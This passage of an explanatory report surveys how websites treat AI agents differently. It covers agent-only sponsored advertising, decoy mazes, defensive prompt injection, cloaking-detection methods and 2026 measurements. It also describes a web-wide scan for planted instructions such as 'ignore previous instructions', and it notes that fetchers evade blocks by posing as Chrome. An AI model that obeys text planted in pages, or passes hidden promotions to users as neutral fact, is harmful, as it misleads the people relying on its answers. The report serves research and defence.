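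The length matters more for the label, because retrieval can separate a long advertisement from it. Many retrieval systems cut a page into pieces, store them separately, and give the model only the pieces that best match a question. Schmalbach's page had about four bytes per token, so a 20 KB advertisement would be about 5,000 tokens. A system using 500-token pieces would cut it into ten. The first would contain the "sponsored content" label, and the last might contain a notice that the advertisement has ended, which Howard described in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*. The eight pieces in between would contain the advertiser's text, with Time as the source and no label.

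Lane inferred this from the page's layout and didn't test it on a real search index. A fetcher that opens the page for a user may well give the model the whole page, including the label, but the model can still leave the label out of its answer. Pachal (2026) writes in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* that the disclosures on product recommendation pages almost never reach AI answers, although by one count 86% of such answers cite at least one page that has a disclosure.

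Suppose Ana asks for a bank without ATM fees, and her assistant recommends Ally and cites Time. Pachal notes that OpenAI has so far responded to the disclosure question by linking to its sources, so that users can check them. The link wouldn't help much here, because Schmalbach searched the human versions of the pages and found no mention of Ally Bank. Ana would find neither the claim nor the label.

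*Every Ad On My Network Was Invisible To Agents* (Lane, 2026) describes a stricter design for Lane's own sites. The Markdown copy has its own address and is the same for every visitor, so anyone can read it. Advertising can take up at most 15% of it. Before publication, a program cuts the page into 500-token pieces and rejects the advertisement if any piece with advertising text doesn't name the brand. Even Lane's own short advertisements exceeded the limit on 92 of his 119 papers, so he left them out.

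Unlike Time's design, Lane's makes the advertisement visible to people. But his test for labels is weaker than it looks, because text can name a brand without disclosing that the brand paid for it. Many pieces of Ally's advertisement would pass the test because its answers already name Ally first.

### The dispute with Perplexity

Time and Mobian argue that they are giving AI systems accurate information about brands that models often get wrong. They point out that they label the advertisements even though no policy on agent advertising required them to. Howard called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to a crawler.

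The label and the markers around each advertisement are better than nothing, since they let an AI company recognise it. But Time calls the content "brand-verified facts", which means that the advertiser checked its own claims. According to Schmalbach, one of Ally's facts is that it describes itself as the only bank "built for life today", and one of PMI's is that certified project managers earn 16% more. The first is a slogan, and the second may be true even if the certificate isn't the reason for the higher pay.

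Howard also believes that models store what they read, which would make an agent more valuable to advertisers than a human reader. His evidence is that some Time articles get more visits from AI services than citations in AI answers. Undercounting citations would produce the same result, so this is weak evidence for charging advertisers more to reach agents.

Perplexity, which has a licensing agreement with Time, rejected the advertisements within two weeks. According to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, it blocked them from influencing its answers and warned that publishers who use them risk a lower trust score in its search index. Perplexity didn't define "deceptive" or explain how the block works. The critics' best argument came from Robert Webster, an AI marketing consultant, who told Digiday that an assistant can repeat a promotional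 claim as neutral fact once the label is gone, even if nobody intends to deceive.

Calling the labelled text itself "deceptive" seems too harsh, but Perplexity has good reason to block it. The advertisement fails the test of equivalence because people never see its claims, and only the software receives the label. The advertiser also gets very little for its money if a model recognises the advertisement and ignores it, but good value if the model treats it as Time's journalism, which misleads the user.

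Time met Perplexity and showed it the two versions side by side, but Perplexity had not changed its position by September. Howard said its crawlers hadn't slowed down either. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have announced a similar block. By late October, Time had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers were launching campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by The Information.

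Other companies now offer similar products. Oasy, a startup in Amsterdam, inserts a short sponsored message that only bots receive. Its co-founder Choy Travers says the message and its disclosure form a single piece, so an AI system can't take in one without the other. This would keep them together when a system splits up the page, but a model can still drop the disclosure when it writes the answer. Travers thinks the AI companies would be responsible for that, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). Oasy benefits from this view, but it's true that only the AI companies control the final answer. Advertising law may divide the responsibility differently.

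### AI Labyrinth

Other site owners want fewer visits from bots. In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth for sites that attract crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Blocking such a crawler alerts its operator, who can then disguise it differently. AI Labyrinth instead adds links that people can't see to the pages a suspected scraper receives. These links lead to AI-generated pages, which link to more AI-generated pages.

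Cloudflare said that it based these pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, but they are unrelated to the site. A crawler that follows the links wastes time and computing power. It also reveals that it is a bot, because a person is very unlikely to follow them four pages deep.

According to Cloudflare's announcement, AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to its network. That figure doesn't show how much the maze reduces this traffic or how often it catches the wrong visitor. Outsiders would find both hard to measure. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) notes that Cloudflare's detection differs between deployments, which complicates repeatable tests.

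A fetcher that reads one page for its user should be little affected, because it still gets the real text and can ignore the extra links. An agent that explores a site is at more risk. If Ana's agent is looking for a hotel's parking rules, it may follow a hidden link and read several pages of unrelated science. It probably won't tell her anything false about parking, but it may stop before finding the answer, or Cloudflare may classify it as a bad bot. Cloudflare said that verified crawlers can browse normally, but that doesn't protect an unverified agent working in the user's own browser.

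### Decoys and scrambled pages

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents a research system for defending computer networks against AI agents that try to break in. The defender plants text where the intruding agent will read it. Some of the text hides valuable machines behind false leads, some consists of honeytokens, which are baits such as fake passwords that expose anyone who uses them, and some tries to trap the agent in a loop. The system uses prompt injection for defence, exploiting weaknesses of language models such as their limited memory.

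They released the tool with 11 practice machines for hacking exercises. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, tested the general idea on a larger scale. It compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers and concluded that decoys still work on AI attackers, but for different reasons than they work on people.

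These studies are about attackers, so they don't show how often a decoy would fool an assistant reading a hotel's website. The planted text doesn't depend on recognising the visitor, so an AI tester hired by the company would run into the same traps. Ana's assistant would have no reason to visit most of the places where a defender would put them. But if a site copied the method onto its public pages, a loop meant for an intruder could also stop her assistant.

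WebCloak, which Li, Qiu and colleagues presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, is closer to Ana's situation because it protects ordinary web pages from AI scrapers. According to *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, it combines "dynamic structural obfuscation" with "semantic labyrinths". The first changes the structure of a page's code so that software can't find the content by its usual markers. The second surrounds the content with context that misleads the language model.

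A defence like this succeeds when an agent extracts as little as possible, whatever its reason for reading the page. A scraper copying a shop's whole catalogue and an assistant checking one price for a customer both need to find the price in the code. The assistant might do better with a screenshot if the page still looks normal on screen. Otherwise it may report that it can't find the price or, worse, report the wrong one.

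### Withholding the best text

A simpler defence is to leave the most valuable data out of what AI systems receive, as the search consultant Mike King advises publishers to do in *The Case for Cloaking for Large Language Models* (King, 2026). He argues that a competitor can otherwise tell ChatGPT to read a page of original research, extract the data and write a new version for the competitor's own site.

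The publisher puts an empty container in the page's HTML and keeps the data in a separate script, which fills the container when a browser runs it. The server withholds that script from any visitor that gives an AI bot's name. People see the whole page, and so does Googlebot, because it runs scripts. King also suggests sending the bots a Markdown copy of the page so that it loads faster.

King didn't test whether this protects anyone's research. He relies on an analysis by Vercel and MERJ of more than 500 million GPTBot fetches, which found no sign that GPTBot ran scripts. GPTBot does download them about 11.5% of the time, and ClaudeBot about 24%, which is a good reason to block the file as well. If the publisher makes the Markdown copy from the complete article, which is an easy mistake to make, the bots will still get the protected data.

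The defence also works poorly against the competitor King describes, who can open the page in a browser and paste the text into ChatGPT. King acknowledges that a determined competitor will use a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome. He estimates that blocking by name stops "the lazy 95%" of automated extraction, but gives no source for the figure.

Honest users can't avoid it so easily, because his list of blocked names includes ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User. Suppose Ana finds a salary survey and asks her assistant what project managers earn in Lyon. The table is on her screen, but the assistant receives only the introduction and an empty container, so it may tell her that the survey has no figures for Lyon. If the server had refused the whole page, the assistant could have told her that it couldn't read the page.

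King advises publishers not to hide anything they want AI systems to cite. This limits the damage to the most valuable material, which is also what readers are most likely to ask about. As with the kettle shop's missing reviews, a one-line notice in the agents' copy saying that text has been left out would largely fix the problem.

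## Detecting cloaking by fetching a page as different visitors

Lane and Schmalbach found *Time*'s advertisements by requesting the same pages while identifying themselves as different visitors, then reading the responses. Researchers have used this method to detect search-engine cloaking for about twenty years. They request a page as a crawler and as a browser, compare the copies, and decide whether any differences indicate cloaking. That decision is the hard part because pages that don't cloak also change between visits.

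### Why exact comparison fails

The strictest test is whether two copies match character for character. A computer can check this quickly by calculating a short number from all the characters on each page and comparing the two numbers. But copies that differ only in the time of the last update fail this test, as Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* explains. Wu and Davison add in *Cloaking and Redirection* that even two almost simultaneous visits can return different banner advertisements.

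An auditor can also misread a real difference by changing several things at once. A simple download tool that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User differs from Chrome in its name, its TLS fingerprint and its ability to run scripts. If the site sends it a different page, any of these could be the reason. Lane made this mistake with curl. Chen and colleagues point out that the reason matters, because the site could be penalising an agent for identifying itself honestly or for being unable to run scripts. To isolate the effect of the name, an auditor can send both requests from the same software on the same connection and change only the name.

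### Comparing sequences of words

A less strict comparison splits each page into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and counts how many the two pages share. For example, one version of the Miramar's page might read "A double room costs 140 euros a night with breakfast included and no refunds", while the agent's version ends in "free cancellation" instead. Each line has 14 words, which make ten five-word shingles. The first eight are the same in both versions, and the last two differ because they contain changed words.

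Between them, the versions have 12 different sequences, which are the eight they share and two more from each. Their similarity, known as the Jaccard coefficient, is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences overall:

similarity = 8/12 = 0.67

dissimilarity = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

Sequences work better than single words because they preserve word order. "Breakfast included, parking extra" and "parking included, breakfast extra" contain the same words but describe different offers.

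The measure depends heavily on page length. If the Miramar changes the same two words in the middle of a 1,000-word page, only six of its 996 sequences change, and the dissimilarity is about 0.01. Chen and colleagues, who use five-word sequences, set their threshold at 0.05. Their separate check for added text ignores additions of up to about eight words. The Miramar's lie would probably pass both checks. A lower threshold might catch it, but would also flag pages with a clock or a new headline.

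Even this comparison produces many false alarms if the auditor doesn't allow for ordinary changes to the page. Chen and colleagues found that, without this allowance, 7.7% to 8.9% of sites appeared to alter their pages for AI agents, but 7.2% also appeared to alter them for a second visit by the same browser. The auditor therefore needs at least two copies from the same kind of visitor to learn how much the page changes by itself.

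### Differences in text and differences in meaning

Wu and Davison, computer scientists at Lehigh University, had already tried this in 2005. They collected 47,170 pages from Google's top results for 257 popular searches and downloaded each page four times, twice as Internet Explorer and twice as Googlebot. They then looked for words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, or the other way round. A headline that changes on every visit is unlikely to fit that pattern. They flagged the 4,083 pages, about 9%, that had more than eight such words.

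Wu and Davison read 100 of these pages and judged that 33 were attempts to manipulate search rankings and 35 were acceptable, but they couldn't decide about the other 32. Some of the acceptable pages only left advertisements out of the crawler's copy. The undecided cases included sites that sent browsers a login page and crawlers the full text.

They therefore distinguished *syntactic cloaking*, any consistent difference between what crawlers and browsers receive, from *semantic cloaking*, a difference in meaning that is likely to deceive a search engine's ranking. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Wu and Davison tried to find semantic cloaking automatically.

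Downloading four copies of every page on the web would have taken too many resources, so they first compared just one crawler copy with one browser copy. They kept a page only if the crawler's copy had more than three words that the browser's copy lacked. This filter reduced 4.38 million addresses from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites, to 364,993 pages.

They then downloaded two more copies of each remaining page and gave all four to a classifier. It used 162 features, including the number of words and links in each copy and the differences between copies. Extra keywords for the crawler suggested cloaking, while a shared stylesheet or copyright notice suggested that the page was not cloaked. They had labelled 1,285 pages from the popular searches by hand to train the classifier. In tests on labelled pages kept out of training, 93% of the pages it flagged were cloaked, and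 it found 85% of the cloaked pages.

It did almost as well on the directory. In a hand-checked sample of 400 pages that had passed the filter, it found 43 of the 52 cloaked pages and raised four false alarms. Wu and Davison estimated that more than 50,000 pages, a little over 1% of the directory, used semantic cloaking. But the sample contained no pages that the filter had discarded, so it can't show how many cloaked pages the filter missed.

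They justified the filter by arguing that spammers are "ambitious" and usually add many keywords. That was reasonable for search spam, but someone deceiving an AI agent may need only one false phrase. The filter would discard the Miramar's page because only "free" and "cancellation" are new. It also ignores any word containing a digit, so it would not detect a changed price.

### What cloaking software checked

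Wu and Davison sent their 2006 training requests from university addresses and acknowledged that they would miss sites that recognise crawlers by address. In *Cloak of Visibility*, published ten years later, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues determined what cloakers checked by examining their software. The team, mostly Google employees, searched underground forums and obtained the ten most discussed cloaking packages, which cost from $167 to $13,188 and ranged from simple WordPress plugins to complete web servers.

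| Signal | Who gets the harmless page | How the team got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Known crawlers and security companies | Used home and mobile connections |
| User-Agent string | Visitors with names containing words such as "google" or "crawler" | Identified itself as Chrome |
| Referrer, the header naming the previous page | Visitors who didn't come from a search engine | Opened a Google search page and clicked a link there |
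| Scripts | Visitors that don't run them | Used a real copy of Chrome |
| Order of actions | Visitors who don't click through within minutes | Clicked the largest element on the page |

Four of the packages came with lists of IP addresses whose visitors were to be deceived. Three used the same subscription service, which cost $350 a year and listed 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines. The service updated its list twice a day and let customers report their visitors, so other customers could soon learn about a crawler that one had noticed. The fourth package's list covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

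Two packages also sent the harmless page to anyone who came back within 24 hours. An auditor who repeats a visit to measure the page's normal variation may get a different page because the visit is a repeat. The auditor needs a large supply of addresses to avoid this.

### Eleven visitors to every page

Invernizzi and colleagues built a detector that fetched every page as 11 different visitors. Three claimed to be Googlebot and connected through Google's network. Six claimed to be Chrome and connected from a cloud data centre, some with a referrer and some without. The two most realistic were a desktop browser on a home connection and a phone on a mobile network. Each visitor fetched the page three times, for a total of 33 fetches per page.

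The detector compared the copies' text, code, images and page structure, the requests each page triggered, and the screenshots pixel by pixel. Headlines change more often than a site's subject, so it also estimated the topics of the text and screenshots to avoid flagging every news site. It compared each visitor's three copies with one another so that the classifier could account for the page's ordinary variation.

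The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 94,946 addresses. About four fifths came from a list of popular websites, which they assumed were honest, and the rest were shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The classifier was right 95.5% of the time, compared with the 79% that a detector would have scored by calling every page honest. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages and missed 18% of the pages labelled as cloaked.

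Some of these errors were mistakes in the labels. A few popular sites carried cloaked advertisements, probably without knowing it, and many of the counterfeit shops didn't cloak at all. Others occurred because sites revised their pages between visits, shops returned random errors, or Cloudflare sometimes stopped a visitor with a "checking your browser" page.

The detector did not need all 11 visitors. It still performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network and without the text comparison. Further cuts roughly doubled the number of cloaked pages it missed, but false alarms stayed fairly low even with only a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Googlebot, all connecting from Google's network or the cloud. A site owner could run a similar setup, but without the Google addresses.

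In the classifier's training data, 41.8% of the cloaked pages used a script to send visitors to another domain, compared with 0.62% of the presumably honest ones. The Miramar doesn't redirect visitors, and its two versions have the same pictures, layout and topic, so this detector would probably miss it too.

### What high-risk searches do to the rates

Invernizzi and colleagues next ran the classifier on 135,577 unlabelled addresses. It flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements as cloaked. But they had deliberately chosen subjects that attract cloakers. The searches were for luxury brands, and the advertisements were for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps.

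These percentages are therefore a poor guide to the web as a whole. Chellapilla and Chickering had already shown in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability* that the amount of cloaking in search results depends on how popular a search is and how much money it can make. Wang and colleagues likewise found far more cloaking in searches for drugs than in searches for trending topics. Cloaking aimed at agents probably varies in the same way, so a survey of popular home pages could find almost none even if it were a serious problem in hotel terms or product comparisons.

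The sample also affects how reliable each flag is, just as a bot detector's flags are less reliable when bots are rare. If 12% of the pages in a sample are cloaked, about 93% of this classifier's flags are correct. If only 1% are cloaked, more than half its flags are wrong. Researchers looking for a rare kind of cloaking on ordinary sites have to check their results by hand or get the false alarm rate well below 0.9%.

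Varying just the address, the referrer and the User-Agent string catches only about a fifth of search-era cloaking, according to conference slides by Invernizzi and colleagues. Almost half of the cloaked advertisements in the study tested whether the visitor ran scripts, and 18% waited for a click. Many of the advertisements' pages changed only part of their content instead of redirecting the visitor to another site.

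A simple test may work better for cloaking aimed at agents than it did for search cloaking. Search cloakers had to recognise scanners that pretended to be people, so they looked for subtle evidence. ChatGPT-User identifies itself by name, and an auditor can easily use the same name.

### Phones, countries and personal pages

Invernizzi and colleagues treated ordinary differences between devices or countries as legitimate. Their detector could recognise CNN's mobile and desktop pages as versions of the same page, but the team accepted that it would miss more cloaking as a result.

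Cloakers can use the same conditions as honest sites. A popular film subtitle site showed an extra panel to people who followed a link to it on an Android phone. The panel sometimes imitated a phone notification and led to an app that filled the phone with advertisements. Another site showed American visitors fake warnings, some of which named their internet provider, but it looked like an unused domain to visitors outside the United States, so an auditor there would have missed the warnings.

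Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to keep adding conditions like these, so they proposed using real visitors' browsers for the comparison. A search engine could attach to each link a short summary of the page its crawler saw. When someone followed the link, the browser would compare the summary with the page that opened and warn the person if the two differed too much. An AI company could do the same with the links in its answers, but this would only help users who click on them.

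The summary could be out of date, which would cause false warnings on news sites. A browser could instead report its own summary to the search engine, which would fetch the page again before acting. But the reports could reveal private content from logged-in pages, and dishonest users could send false reports to get a competitor removed.

### Detectors that adapt to the site

More recent detectors are designed to identify which visitors a site is meant to reach. Most of this work is about phishing, in which a page imitates a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords. Phishing sites often send security scanners a harmless page.

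Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, use past cases to choose the disguise. Their system works as follows:

1. It visits the suspicious address once and records the domain's registration, the server's responses and the page's structure.
2. It searches a database for similar sites and selects up to five visits that reached the phishing page and five that didn't.
3. A language model reads these cases and proposes a browser, a country and a type of connection.
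4. The system visits again with that profile and passes the result to a phishing detector.

In a March 2025 test on 32,487 suspicious addresses, the language model proposed 91 different profiles, and more than half of its choices were home connections in Japan. With the best of three phishing detectors, the system classified 92.7% of addresses correctly. The same detector classified 58.9% correctly with a fixed crawler in a US data centre and 64.4% with a randomly chosen user profile. The random profile's poor result suggests that an auditor has to resemble the intended victim, not just an ordinary person.

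The cheapest language model cost $0.002 per address and was also the most accurate, so an AI company could afford to check many pages this way. But part of the detector's improvement may have come from something other than getting past cloaking. Getting past cloaking should help it find more phishing sites, and it did find more, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy on harmless sites also rose from 52.4% to 89.6%.

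The system also relies on phishing sites resembling one another, which they often do because criminals reuse the same kits. But a hotel website whose developer wrote one special rule may not resemble anything in the database.

PhishParrot doesn't solve puzzles or click through a site's checks, but *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) does both with an AI agent in a real browser. The agent reads the email that contained the link and acts like a customer who believed it, using an invented name and password. In one case it solved 8 + 7 to get past a puzzle. A separate agent judges the recording of the visit, so it never opens the dangerous page.

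On 708 addresses, TraceScope found 78% of the phishing pages, and 94% of the pages it flagged as phishing were phishing. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on 111 addresses submitted during real use. Of the 71 that were still online, 18 blocked a standard automation script but worked normally for people. A simpler study would probably have recorded those 18 as dead. TraceScope doesn't attempt pages that open only in a particular country.

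### Addresses that an auditor can't use

All these disguises help an auditor get the page that a person would see. To detect cloaking aimed at agents, the auditor also needs the page that the agent receives. Copying the agent's name may not be enough to get that page, because an outsider can't send requests from the agent's published IP addresses.

Invernizzi and colleagues avoided this problem with Googlebot because Google let them use its crawling network. OpenAI could similarly send one request as ChatGPT-User from its published addresses and another as an ordinary browser from a home connection. An outside researcher can send the second request but has to ask ChatGPT to make the first and rely on it to report what it received.

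## How often websites treated AI agents differently in 2026

Chen and colleagues combined both approaches in October 2026. Their own software opened popular websites under names such as ChatGPT-User and Chrome, and they also used Anthropic's real fetcher to open a few hundred pages. Their results are the best available estimate of how often sites treat agents differently, but they are much better evidence about sites refusing agents than about sites showing them false content.

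The team started with the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a popularity ranking, of which 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. They merged duplicates, such as one search engine's 137 country domains, and excluded sites that didn't respond reliably to Chrome, which left 4,705 sites.

### Fifteen names compared with Chrome

The software requested each site's homepage and up to two inner pages under 15 names. Eight belonged to AI companies' fetchers and crawlers or to CCBot, which collects pages for the public archive Common Crawl. The others included Googlebot, Firefox, two automation tools, an invented research bot and a visitor that called itself Chrome but asked for Markdown. All the requests copied Chrome's TLS fingerprint, so a site that treated ChatGPT-User differently from Chrome could distinguish them only by name.

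For each page, Chrome made the first and last requests, and the 15 other visitors came between them in random order. The sequence took a minute or two. Most visits came from a university network. For a sample of 2,000 sites, the team repeated the homepage visits from a home connection and from a data centre in Australia.

The two Chrome copies show how much a page changes by itself. The team measured the distance between two copies by their five-word sequences, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and calculated what they call displacement:

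displacement = distance from the agent's copy to the nearer Chrome copy − distance between the two Chrome copies

Here are two pages with invented numbers:

| | News page | Product page |
|---|---|---|
| First Chrome copy to last Chrome copy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Agent's copy to first Chrome copy | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Agent's copy to last Chrome copy | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Displacement | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 | 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32 |
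| Above the threshold of 0.05? | No | Yes |

The news page changed its headlines during the visits. Comparing the agent's copy with only the first Chrome copy would have flagged the page, because the difference of 0.14 is well above the 0.05 cutoff. The product page hardly changed between Chrome's visits, so those changes can't explain why the agent's copy is so different.

Displacement can miss a short passage added to a long page, so the team also counted the words in sentences that appeared in neither Chrome copy. They then subtracted the number of new words the page normally gains between two Chrome visits. They flagged a page if either measure was too high.

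Chrome also made a third visit at a random point among the others. Because the browser was the same, any difference flagged in this copy had to be a false alarm. The team used half the sites to set thresholds that would produce false alarms on at most 1% of sites, then applied them to the other half. The actual false alarm rate was 0.9%.

To test what the method misses, they built 1,480 pages and altered most of them only for visitors using AI names. The method detected 97% of the alterations and didn't flag any unaltered page. With only one Chrome copy for comparison, it would have detected 77%. But the shortest passages they added were 12 words long, and the method found only 42% of the smallest cuts, which removed a tenth of the text. The 97% therefore overstates how often it would detect a change as small as the Miramar's, or a shop dropping a few bad reviews.

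### Refusals

These results are for ten of the visitors, on the university network. A site counts if it refused or altered any page tested.

| Name given | Sites that refused | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
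| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests, a download tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |

About one site in five refused software that identified itself as ChatGPT-User but served the same software when it identified itself as Chrome. In a repeat test four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of software using AI names happened again, so they weren't random errors.

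Sites didn't single out AI, however. They refused the fake Googlebot about as often as the fake ChatGPT-User, and the download tool slightly more often. They refused the unknown bot much less often, presumably because its name wasn't on any blocklist.

Many of these decisions seem to come from CDNs. Cloudflare and Akamai serve 49% of the sites but account for 75% of the refusals. Of the sites on Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests that the blocking there is aimed at bots in general. Of those on Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the unknown bot but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, so the name must have mattered. Some site owners may have turned on a CDN's bot protection without considering whether it would block ChatGPT.

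Less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, refused the three user-triggered fetchers less often than more popular sites did, at rates of 8% to 11%. About 20% to 22% still refused training crawlers. Many smaller sites may use a standard rule against AI training but have no particular objection to an assistant that reads a page for its user.

### The real fetcher and its imitation

All these visitors were imitations, which a site could detect by checking network addresses. The team therefore used Anthropic's real fetcher to try to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to the imitation of Claude-User. The fetcher received 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%.

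If those proportions hold for all the sites that refused the imitation, the real Claude-User would fail to get a page on about 4% of popular sites (17.7% × 0.23) instead of 18%. Most of those failures would happen because Claude-User itself declined to fetch the page. The real fetcher also used different software from the imitation, so its address may not be the only reason it did better. The team didn't test OpenAI's or Perplexity's fetcher this way. The 21% figure is the share of popular sites that refused a request claiming, without proof, to come from ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that a fifth of popular sites refuse ChatGPT itself.

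Chen and colleagues conclude that large companies lose little by being honest that their agents are AI, while everyone else, including people who build agents with open-source tools, loses a lot. This is only partly right. An independent developer has no reason to call an agent ChatGPT-User. An agent with a new name would probably be treated more like the unknown bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. The problem is serious only for developers who keep the default name of a tool such as python-requests.

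Software can often get past these blocks by hiding that it is an AI agent or a bot. On the university network, 61% of the refusals of requests sent under AI names disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. In a study of bot detection, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) similarly found that 75% of the sites that blocked only headless Chromium, a version that runs without a window, let it in once its headers no longer identified it as headless.

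### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't mention

Robots.txt does not reliably show which sites will refuse an AI assistant. 88% of the refusals of user-triggered fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt allowed them. Of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed a fetcher, 62% sent it the page anyway and left it to the fetcher to comply.

Liu, Luo and colleagues documented this mismatch in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). In October 2024, they visited the 10,000 most popular sites, first as Chrome and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Of those sites, 1,433 (14%) blocked the crawlers, but only 35 of the 1,433 named either crawler in robots.txt.

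Refusals have probably become more common since then. Liu and colleagues couldn't judge 1,487 sites that blocked their automated browser whatever name it used. Without those sites, the refusal rate in their study is about 17%, compared with 28% for ClaudeBot in 2026. But the later study tried up to three pages on each site and used a different selection of sites, which could explain some of the increase.

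The 2024 study also wasn't designed to find altered pages. The team looked for error codes and large differences in response length. When the code was the same but the length differed, they checked by hand and found pages announcing a block. The Miramar's change adds only seven characters to its page, so this test would miss it.

 

### Why a refusal is not cloaking

Overall, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of popular websites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Adding the last two figures would overstate how many sites show ChatGPT something different from what people see, because a refusal doesn't give the agent a false version of the page. Software can recognise most refusals, since 82% of refusals to AI names used the standard code 403 and another 4% used 402, which requests payment.

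An AI assistant can still give a bad answer when a website refuses its request. Chen and colleagues gave six language models the text of 38 block pages and asked them about the sites. They then compared these answers with answers based on the page a browser received. The two differed materially 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers based on two browser copies differed from each other. The assistant's developer can fix this by having it stop when a site refuses its request.

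### Altered pages

Sites altered pages for AI names much less often than they refused them access. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered pages, depending on the AI name, but 2.9% also did so for the unknown bot. Only the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points (roughly 14 to 80 of the 4,705 sites), seems specific to AI names. Sites altered pages for Googlebot more often than for any AI name, so the older practice of making separate pages for search engines is still more common than making them for AI.

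Some of the difference is harmless. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of sites sent a finished page to requests under AI names but sent the browser one that needed scripts to complete it, which is the pattern dynamic rendering produces. For the unknown bot, the figure was 0.1%.

The team then searched for text written for AI systems and missing from the browser's copy. A language model sorted the extra passages and flagged 177 sites, but most of those passages were block notices and requests to sign in. Four sites remained after the team checked by hand. Two sent documentation written for coding agents, and one sent an introduction for AI readers of its documentation. The fourth, a news publisher that was apparently *Time*, sent a page with a bank's sponsored text in response to requests that used any AI name.

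Four sites out of 4,705 is fewer than one in a thousand, but this isn't the rate of deception. The study found no lies told only to agents, though it didn't check the altered pages for them. The reviewers read only passages that the language model had marked as addressed to AI, sponsored or containing instructions, and passages that mentioned subjects such as AI or sponsorship. An ordinary false statement, such as a hotel telling agents that parking was free, would probably have passed as normal variation.

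### Instructions that anyone can read

Most sites that addressed AI systems did so openly. Of the 77 sites found to serve AI agents wording typical of text aimed at a model, 76 sent the same text to browsers.

On 19 sites, the Markdown copies, which any visitor can request, contained text addressed to AI systems, usually to point them to an index of the site. Two of these sites told agents to trust the page over what they had learned in training, and a third told assistants how to describe the company behind the site and which categories not to put it in.

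The index is usually the site's llms.txt file, which lists its important pages. Common Crawl notes that the file neither permits nor blocks anything and that crawlers don't have to read it. It also cites an estimate that fewer than 0.005% of all websites have one. Among popular sites, 17% of the 6,648 domains that answered Chrome had the file. On about 70 sites, it contained directions such as how to describe the company or which of its products to recommend to users asking for that kind of product.

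### Effects on answers

Chen and colleagues also had the six models answer questions from 331 altered pages. Where a site had removed text, the model judging the answers found a material difference 61 to 78 percentage points more often than it did when comparing answers from two browser copies. Removing text changed answers even more often than replacing it did.

Even browser copies led to materially different answers up to 25% of the time, so comparing them with each other was necessary. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons. However, the models were fairly small or old, and the largest was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. A better model might ignore more block notices, but it couldn't recover text missing from the copy it received.

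The published directions had a smaller effect. The team took 66 of them from llms.txt files and wrote relevant questions, such as ones about a product that a site's owner wanted models to recommend. Without the direction, 50% of answers still agreed with it, perhaps because the homepage made the same point. Including it raised the figure to 57%. A warning that the text was untrusted lowered both figures by about three points.

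### Scans that see one copy of each page

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covered far more of the web in its search for instructions to AI systems, but used only one copy of each page. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches, discarded articles that only discussed prompt injection, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

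The 77 sites in the later study are more than 1% of those tested, a far larger share. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because the later study counted milder wording, such as a request to prefer one product, and covered only popular sites.

Results from two specialised search engines for internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half told the AI to produce rubbish, such as random numbers. About 4,000 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,000 to make bots reveal themselves. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or person, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. When 100 of the instructions were tested on 13 models in four formats, the models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of their runs.

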